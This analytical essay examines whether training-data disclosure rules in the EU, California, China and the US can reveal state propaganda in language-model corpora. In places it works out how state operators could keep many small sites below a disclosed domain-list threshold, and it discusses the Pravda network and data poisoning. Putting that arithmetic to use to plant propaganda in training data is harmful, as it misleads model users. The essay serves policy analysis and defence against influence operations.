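FineWeb, the English corpus that Li and colleagues searched for state media, gives an idea of how much of a corpus a list of domains would cover. Hugging Face's *EU Training Data Transparency* reports that an early version contained 4 million domains. The top 1,000 supplied 13 percent of the pages, and the top 10,000 supplied 28 percent. A large developer that had crawled these sites itself would have to name 400,000 domains. A small one would have to name only 1,000, leaving the sources of 87 percent of its pages undisclosed.

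If a small developer's corpus had a billion pages, distributed across domains as in FineWeb, the domains ranked from 1,001 to 10,000 would supply 15 percent of them, or nearly 17,000 pages each on average. A state could therefore run 200 sites with 10,000 pages each without any of them reaching the list. Together they would supply 2 million pages, or 0.2 percent of the corpus, about the same share as all the world's state media had in FineWeb's 2025 crawls. A single outlet with 2 million pages would be among the 25 largest domains.

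A large developer's list would be much harder to avoid. The domains ranked from 10,001 to 400,000 can supply at most the remaining 72 percent of pages, so the smallest domain on the list can have no more than about 1,850 pages, and all 200 sites would appear. To keep the same 2 million pages off the list, the operators would need more than a thousand sites, and perhaps many more. These figures are rough because the template ranks domains by the size of their content, not by their number of pages.

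The Pravda network would probably be visible on such a list. The template uses main domains, not subdomains, so all the editions on news-pravda.com would count together. If the operators had kept their earlier separate sites, the smaller ones might have fallen below the threshold.

A reader of the disclosed list would still have to recognise the names. Someone who already had VIGINUM's list of 193 sites could search for them in seconds, but 200 unfamiliar local news sites among 400,000 domains would go unnoticed. The disclosed list does not show who owns a site or which sites belong together.

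The list also would not show how much text came from each domain, so nobody could use it to calculate the share of state media in the training data. A reader could learn that a developer had crawled TASS, but not whether the model trained on 500 of its articles or 5 million. Maynard makes a similar criticism of the whole template, under which developers report whether they used a type of source but not how much of it.

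Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* that developers could not tell whether to rank domains in one list or separately for text, images and video. If a developer ranked them together by file size, video sites would push text-only news sites down the list.

The exceptions leave larger gaps:

- A developer does not have to list domains for pages it took from Common Crawl. If it names the crawls, a researcher can search them, though without knowing which pages passed the developer's filters. If it names only "Common Crawl", the researcher has more than a decade of crawls to choose from.
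- A developer that used 10 trillion tokens of public text would not have to name a dataset of less than 300 billion. All 118 million state media articles in Li and colleagues' collection would fit within that limit, even at 1,000 tokens each.
- A developer that licensed a state news agency's archive would not have to name the agency.

A list of domains would also not show state text copied onto other sites. Most of the Chinese state text that Waight and colleagues found was on such sites, so even a complete list, with the exact amount of text taken from each domain, would give a poor estimate of state influence.

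Summaries are most informative for this purpose when the developers used public datasets and named them. According to Maynard, the developers of Apertus and SmolLM3 did no crawling themselves, so they had no domains to list. But researchers can search the named datasets for known state articles, including reprints. Li and colleagues have also already counted the pages from state media sites in FineWeb, a public dataset.

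### California's AB 2013 and xAI's challenge

AB 2013 applies to generative AI systems that developers have made available to Californians since 1 January 2022, so unlike the EU law it already covers older models. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, lists its 12 disclosure topics. Developers must describe:

- the sources or owners of their datasets, how the data serves the system's purpose, and what kinds of data the sets contain
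- how many data points there are, as a range or an estimate if necessary
- whether the data includes personal or aggregate consumer information, or material protected by copyright, patents or trademarks
- whether they bought or licensed the data, how they cleaned or processed it, and when they collected and first used it
- whether they used synthetic data

The law exempts some security, aviation and defence systems, but not small companies or open models.

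California's requirement to give sources or owners could in principle reveal more about a deal with a state than the EU template does. A developer that licensed a state news agency's archive would arguably have to name the agency. But the law requires only a "high-level summary", and companies have read this broadly. OpenAI's disclosure covers its systems together and refers to public material, partnerships, users, human trainers and synthetic data. xAI's also describes broad groups, including public internet data and third-party material. A reader could not learn from either disclosure whether RT or Xinhua was among the sources.

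AB 2013 sets no penalties of its own. California would probably enforce it through its general law against unfair business practices, and the state's Department of Justice has asked for money to do so.

xAI has asked the courts to stop California from enforcing the law against it. The company argues that the law violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak about how it builds Grok, that its terms are too vague, and that making xAI reveal trade secrets amounts to taking its property. California replies that the summaries are factual information about a product, which the state has more freedom to require. It also argues that they help people judge where a model's biases might come from, which is the closest either side has come to the question of state influence.

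On 4 March 2026, federal district judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law for xAI while the case continued. He considered the disclosures likely to be commercial speech, which has weaker constitutional protection, and found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, which heard the case on 18 November. One of the judges, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not ruled by 28 November, according to Popular AI, and xAI must comply in the meantime. The appeals court's ruling will decide only whether xAI gets temporary relief, so the constitutional questions may take much longer to settle.

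### Trade secrets and other reasons for saying little

xAI told the appeals court that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals which data to collect. This is a reasonable concern if a developer has found an unusual source or paid people to create data. It is less convincing for the largest websites, which any competitor with a crawler can find. Hugging Face notes that in 2021 Google DeepMind published the top 20 domains in one of its web datasets, which supplied 15 percent of the data. California's lawyers also say that xAI has not identified any specific trade secret that the law would make it publish.

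The Commission accepted part of the trade-secret argument when it wrote the template. It did not require the exact mix of sources and asked for very little about licensed data. Open Future, a European think tank that had proposed a fuller version, complains in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* that the Commission replaced precise amounts with broad ranges. These ranges do little to distinguish models. Maynard found that SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters, falls in the same top range for text as Gemini 3 Pro.

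Lawsuits give developers another motive to withhold lists of the domains they scrape, though they are unlikely to say so publicly. The owner of any listed domain might sue, which for rightsholders is a reason to require the list. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, and the AI Accountability Lab found no information about scraped domains in Anthropic's summaries.

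Developers could also argue that a detailed list would help propagandists, as a published corpus would. Site owners can already see GPTBot's visits in their server records, but exact page counts for small sites would show them how many of their pages survived filtering. Counts for large outlets such as RT or the BBC would give an attacker almost nothing useful.

Some demands for disclosure are excessive. Techdirt's *California’s AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026) criticises another Californian bill, which would make developers identify the copyrighted works in their training data. It argues that the necessary information often doesn't exist. There is no complete register of who owns the text on billions of web pages. A list of domains avoids this problem because a crawler needs the address of every page it visits.

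The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech organisation at Columbia University, supports California in the xAI case. Its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that a few large companies control what the public knows about systems that increasingly shape the information people receive. That argument applies well to state influence, since neither users nor foreign ministries can check a company's assurance that it keeps propaganda out of its training data.

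More disclosure isn't automatically useful. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares these policies to nutrition labels and says that policymakers have paid too little attention to research on what makes disclosure effective. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) argues that a list of a dataset's contents leaves out the practices and reasons behind it. The practices relevant to propaganda include which filters a developer used and how often it repeated the remaining pages in training.

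Two fairly small changes would make the EU summaries much more useful for detecting state influence. The first is to state how much data came from each domain. Open Future (2024) proposed a weighted list of the top 5 percent of domains or 100,000 domains, for each type of data. With it, a researcher could add up the weights of the outlets in State Media Monitor's database and get a minimum figure for the amount of state media in the training data. The list would have to include pages from Common Crawl, or developers that relied on it would still have little to report.

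The second is to let researchers ask about particular sites. The European Commission already recommends that developers tell rightsholders, on request, whether they scraped a given domain and used its content for training. This is voluntary, but the Commission could make it compulsory and extend it to researchers who investigate influence operations. VIGINUM could then submit its 193 addresses and get an answer for each, including sites too small to appear on any list, without the developer having to publish the rest of its sources. Researchers could ask only about networks that investigators had already exposed. To find others, someone would need to inspect the data itself, which the developer could allow in confidence.

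## China's rules on which sources may train a model

China is the clearest case of a state deliberately choosing what language models learn from. The EU and California ask developers to describe their training data, while China also restricts which sources they may use. Developers there are supposed to test each source before collecting from it, reject it if too much of its content is illegal or harmful, and keep records for inspection. Party media and official bodies also supply approved training text.

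### From the 2023 measures to the 2025 standards

The legal basis is the interim measures on generative AI that the Cyberspace Administration of China (the internet regulator) and six other agencies brought into force on 15 August 2023. The measures require lawful data sources and content that upholds "core socialist values". Services that could sway public opinion must also pass a security assessment.

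The measures left the details to TC260, the committee that writes China's cyber security standards. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003, 2024) introduced the test for sources. According to SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, the document provided clear criteria for the security assessment.

Two national standards followed on 1 November 2025. The main one, GB/T 45654, the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), keeps the test and adds instructions for auditors. GB/T 45652 covers training data in more detail. Its 2024 draft, the Standardization Administration of China's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (2024), would have required developers to attach a web address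 or other record of origin to every document.

The "T" in these names means the standard is recommended, not compulsory. But GB/T 45654 is meant to support the official registration of AI services, so a company that wants to launch a chatbot has a strong reason to follow it. Marketing-Interactive's *Chinese censors reportedly test AI models to embody 'socialist values'* relays a Financial Times report that the regulator tested models from ByteDance, Alibaba, Moonshot and 01.AI with questions, mostly about Xi Jinping and other sensitive subjects, and reviewed their training data.

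### Putting one source through the test

Suppose a developer in Beijing wants to use a Chinese-language news site based in Taiwan. Most of the site's articles are about business, sport and entertainment, but some support Taiwanese independence. Under GB/T 45654, the developer would proceed as follows:

1. Before collecting anything, it checks a random sample. If its staff read 400 articles and flag 28, the share is 7 percent. The limit is 5 percent, so the developer may not collect from the site at all.
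2. If they flag only 16 articles (4 percent), the developer may collect. It then samples what it has collected, and if more than 5 percent is unacceptable this time, it may not train on any of it.
3. It filters every document that remains, using keywords, classifiers and manual checks, to remove the unacceptable ones.
4. It keeps a record of where and when it collected the text.
5. It combines the articles with domestic text in a "reasonable" proportion, because Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macao count as foreign for this purpose.

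If 4 percent of a site's articles contain prohibited content, the developer loses only those 16 in every 400. At 7 percent, the site is over the 5 percent limit and the developer loses all 400, including harmless articles on subjects such as football. A news site with a lively politics section is therefore much more likely to be excluded than one that avoids politics, while a state news agency should pass easily.

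The standard doesn't specify how large the first samples must be. If 6 percent of a site's articles are unacceptable, a random sample of 100 will fall at or under the limit about 44 percent of the time, and a sample of 4,000 will do so less than 1 percent of the time. A developer that wanted to keep a borderline site could choose a small sample.

Developers have more leeway in what they count as a source, which can be a domain, a data supplier or an open dataset. If the Taiwanese articles arrive as part of a large open dataset, the developer can apply the 5 percent limit to the whole dataset, where one site barely affects the result. Only the document filter would then be able to exclude the articles.

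The rule on mixing requires a corpus that includes foreign text to balance it with domestic text, though the standard sets no ratio. Auditors accept a corpus with no foreign text.

TC260-003 also had a stricter clause, which barred developers from training on any information that China blocks. Read literally, this clause would rule out Wikipedia. The 2025 standard's rules on sources omit it, but developers may still think it safer to avoid blocked sites.

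Auditors later inspect at least 4,000 items of each type of filtered data, such as text or images, and at least 96 percent must be acceptable. Software checks at least a tenth of the filtered data, and at least 98 percent of that must pass. Auditors also pick at least 1,000 items that the developer collected itself and look for records of their origin.

Researchers in Europe would like to see much the same records. DeepSeek helped to draft GB/T 45654, and if the company follows the standard, it knows where its training data came from. Yet its EU summary received a poor grade for transparency. In China, the records are read by the regulator or an auditor rather than the public.

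### What counts as illegal or harmful

GB/T 45654 lists 29 risks for training data. Most of them would fit in an American company's policy. Nine concern discrimination, for example by sex, age or religion. Others cover pornography, the promotion of terrorism, defamation, breaches of privacy and copyright infringement.

The list begins, however, with incitement to subvert state power and overthrow the socialist system. The next entry covers harm to national security, national interests or the "national image", and the one after that covers separatism and threats to national unity or social stability. An accurate report on a labour camp in Xinjiang could easily count as harming the national image, and the entry makes no exception for true statements.

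The list also includes "false and harmful information", which in principle covers false claims by Chinese officials, but a reviewer at a company that needs the government's approval is unlikely to flag a Xinhua article on these grounds.

The standard sets out more thorough checks for the category that contains the political risks. Developers need a library of at least 10,000 keywords, with at least 200 for each risk in that category and 100 for each type of discrimination. The standard sets no minimum for individual commercial or privacy risks. Developers should update the library every week, which lets them add the names of new scandals and protests.

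### The official reasons and the critics' reading

The authorities justify these rules on grounds of safety, legality and quality. The introduction to the final version of GB/T 45652, the Standardization Administration of China's *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025), says that training data directly determines the quality and security of what a model generates. That is true, and parts of the standards would be good practice in any country, such as the requirements that developers respect robots.txt, get consent for personal data and check models for backdoors. The draft of GB/T 45652 also names data poisoning as a risk.

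Chinese writers also argue that foreign models are already slanted. Li (2024), in *建设新时代中国特色中文人工智能语料库的思考* ("Thoughts on Building a Chinese AI Corpus with Chinese Characteristics for the New Era"), complains that less than 0.1 percent of the training text for models such as ChatGPT is Chinese, while more than 92 percent is English. Li, who works at the library of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, fears that Chinese users will absorb Western values from these models. A similar worry led Tilde to filter Russian text, but Tilde was trying to undo the effects of censorship, while Li wants stricter political control of training data.

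Critics see the standards as censorship with some ordinary safety rules attached. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that translates Chinese policy documents, concludes in *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025) that the standards reflect the leadership's concern about output the Communist Party finds objectionable. CSET doubts that companies rushing to release new models follow all the guidance, and it criticises the standards body for publishing full texts months late. By December 2025, CSET had still not found a public copy of the final GB/T 45652, which had been in force for several weeks.

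Each description is accurate for different entries on the list. But the political entries are hard to defend as safety rules because they protect the government from criticism rather than users from harm.

### Approved text to train on

The other half of GB/T 45654 covers the model's answers. At least 90 percent of sampled answers must be free of the listed risks. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions on one list, such as requests for illegal content, and no more than 5 percent of those on another, which includes questions about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs". A developer therefore can't pass just by removing unacceptable text from the training data and having the model refuse political questions. The model has to give acceptable answers, and approved corpora supply the material for them.

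The best documented of these datasets came from a committee under the internet regulator. The Decoder's *CCP releases politically approved LLM dataset with 50 billion tokens* describes 100 million items that the government had cleared as consistent with its policies. The dataset's 50 billion tokens equal about a third of 1 percent of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained its V3 model, so it is too small to produce a leading model on its own.

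The dataset could still matter a good deal on Chinese politics, because that topic is a small part of any large corpus. It is about 15,000 times as large as the set of scripted news that shifted a small model's answers in the experiment by Waight and colleagues, although the effect would be weaker in a full corpus.

Party newspapers have turned their archives into a similar product. At a media conference in Wuhan in June 2026, the online arm of People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper, launched a service that supplies text and data tools to the media industry. The online arm's partners in a "mainstream values corpus" alliance include the speech technology company iFlytek, the academic database CNKI, China Telecom's cloud business and Peking University, according to *推动媒体深度融合 提高舆论引导能力* (People's Daily, 2026).

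The newspaper's technology company also announced an AI system with two firms from the Kingsoft software group. The system drafts and proofreads official documents for party and government bodies, public institutions and state-owned companies, and relies on the People's Daily corpus. Xinhua is using its own archive to develop an AI agent for political news. People's Daily gave no size for either collection. The customers it named are mostly official bodies that already have to write in the Party's language, so these products are weak evidence of influence on the general public.

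Much larger official figures count a different category, "high-quality datasets". People's Daily (2026) quotes the head of the National Data Administration as saying that China had built more than 100,000 of these by the end of 2025, totalling 890 petabytes. The article's examples include battery and clothing manufacturing, and nothing in it suggests that the datasets are mainly political.

*人工智能公共语料库建设、共享与开放* (Wang, He and Zheng, 2026) found that local governments' efforts to build and share public text corpora for AI were still at an exploratory stage. Worries about security and compliance were among the obstacles it identified, so strict content rules may be slowing the state's own programme.

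Researchers have also made approved material for post-training. *CVC* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) presents about 258,000 Chinese value rules for aligning models. *CMV-LLM* describes a model fine-tuned on selected Chinese data and reports that it reflected China's "mainstream values" more accurately than several popular models. The test measured agreement with those values, which the training was designed to produce.

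Li also proposes sending approved text abroad through a free national corpus that draws on People's Daily data and the Xuexi Qiangguo study app. China would promote the corpus on data platforms around the world until it became the basic source of Chinese text for models everywhere. Developers could also compare other Chinese corpora with it to correct their political positions. This is one librarian's proposal, not government policy, but it describes a deliberate version of the influence that Waight and colleagues think has so far been unintended.

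### How slanted Chinese models are, and why

Audits have found that leading Chinese models favour the Chinese government. In January 2025, NewsGuard tested DeepSeek's chatbot on 15 false claims spread by China, Russia and Iran. In 60 percent of its answers, the chatbot presented the Chinese government's point of view, sometimes when the question had not mentioned China. In September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models it tested.

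CAISI is part of a government that competes with China over AI, and it chose which narratives to count as misleading. But its findings are consistent with the academic comparison that ranked DeepSeek V4 Pro as the most pro-China model.

CAISI ran downloaded copies of DeepSeek's models on its own servers, so a filter in the app can't explain the slant it found. That leaves post-training and pretraining data as possible sources.

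Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked Chinese and foreign models 145 questions about Chinese politics. The Chinese models refused more often and gave shorter, less accurate answers. Responses differed more between Chinese and foreign models than between questions asked in Chinese and in English. If the Chinese-language web were the main cause, the language of the question should have mattered more.

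In February 2025, the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 model that it had retrained to answer questions on about 300 topics that China censors. It did this without repeating the pretraining, which also suggests that R1's refusals came mostly from post-training. The project is weaker evidence about what R1 had learned from its original data, because Perplexity's new examples could have taught it some facts that the original data lacked. A model can also stop refusing questions and still describe the Chinese government too favorably.

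Nobody has published a comparison of the same model trained with and without China's source test, so the test's effect is unknown. It may be fairly small, because the rules on a model's answers give developers a direct reason to correct the model in post-training, which takes less work than vetting trillions of tokens and is easier for an official to check.

TC260-003 applies to services for the public in mainland China, not to a model that someone downloads in Brazil. But a developer has little reason to train a separate model for users abroad. Many of the most widely used open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are Chinese. A product built on one of them lacks the original app's filter but keeps the effects of the model's pretraining and post-training.

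The slant matters little in a coding assistant, but much more in a school tutor or a program that summarises the news. The company could retrain the model, as Perplexity did, if it knows about it and can afford to. No one has measured how much of the slant reaches users through such products.

### The American order on "ideological neutrality"

The United States has no comparable rule on sources, but it uses government purchasing to influence how models answer. In July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It tells federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

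| | China's standards | US order |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to comply | Companies that offer generative AI to the public | Companies that sell language models to federal agencies |
| What it controls | Training sources, training text and answers | Answers, and judgements that developers deliberately build in |
| What a company risks | Failing the assessment it needs to launch | Losing a contract and paying to replace the model |

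The American order is much narrower. A company can avoid it by not selling to the government, and a company that does sell can satisfy much of it by disclosing its instructions to the model and its test results. The order doesn't require anyone to remove a newspaper or website from their training data. It also states that the government should be hesitant to regulate how models work in the private market.

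The order is not ideologically neutral, though, because the only "dogma" it singles out is diversity, equity and inclusion, which it describes as including concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. A developer that wants federal contracts therefore has more reason to worry about a left-wing slant than a right-wing one. If it sells the same model to everyone, any changes it makes to win those contracts will also affect its other customers. Another administration could keep the order's wording about neutrality and single out a different "dogma".

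The same is true of the Chinese test. If a European regulator copied the sampling, the 5 percent limit and the record-keeping, but replaced the political entries with false claims from sanctioned Russian outlets, TASS might fail and the Taiwanese news site would pass. Models trained under the same procedure would then learn a different account of the world.

The procedure can therefore be useful to a government that rejects the Chinese list, because it is sensible to check sources before and after collection and to record where each document came from. The political power lies in writing the list and deciding what violates it. The Chinese rules don't require developers to publish the names of rejected sites or let those sites appeal, so a publisher may never learn that it has been left out.
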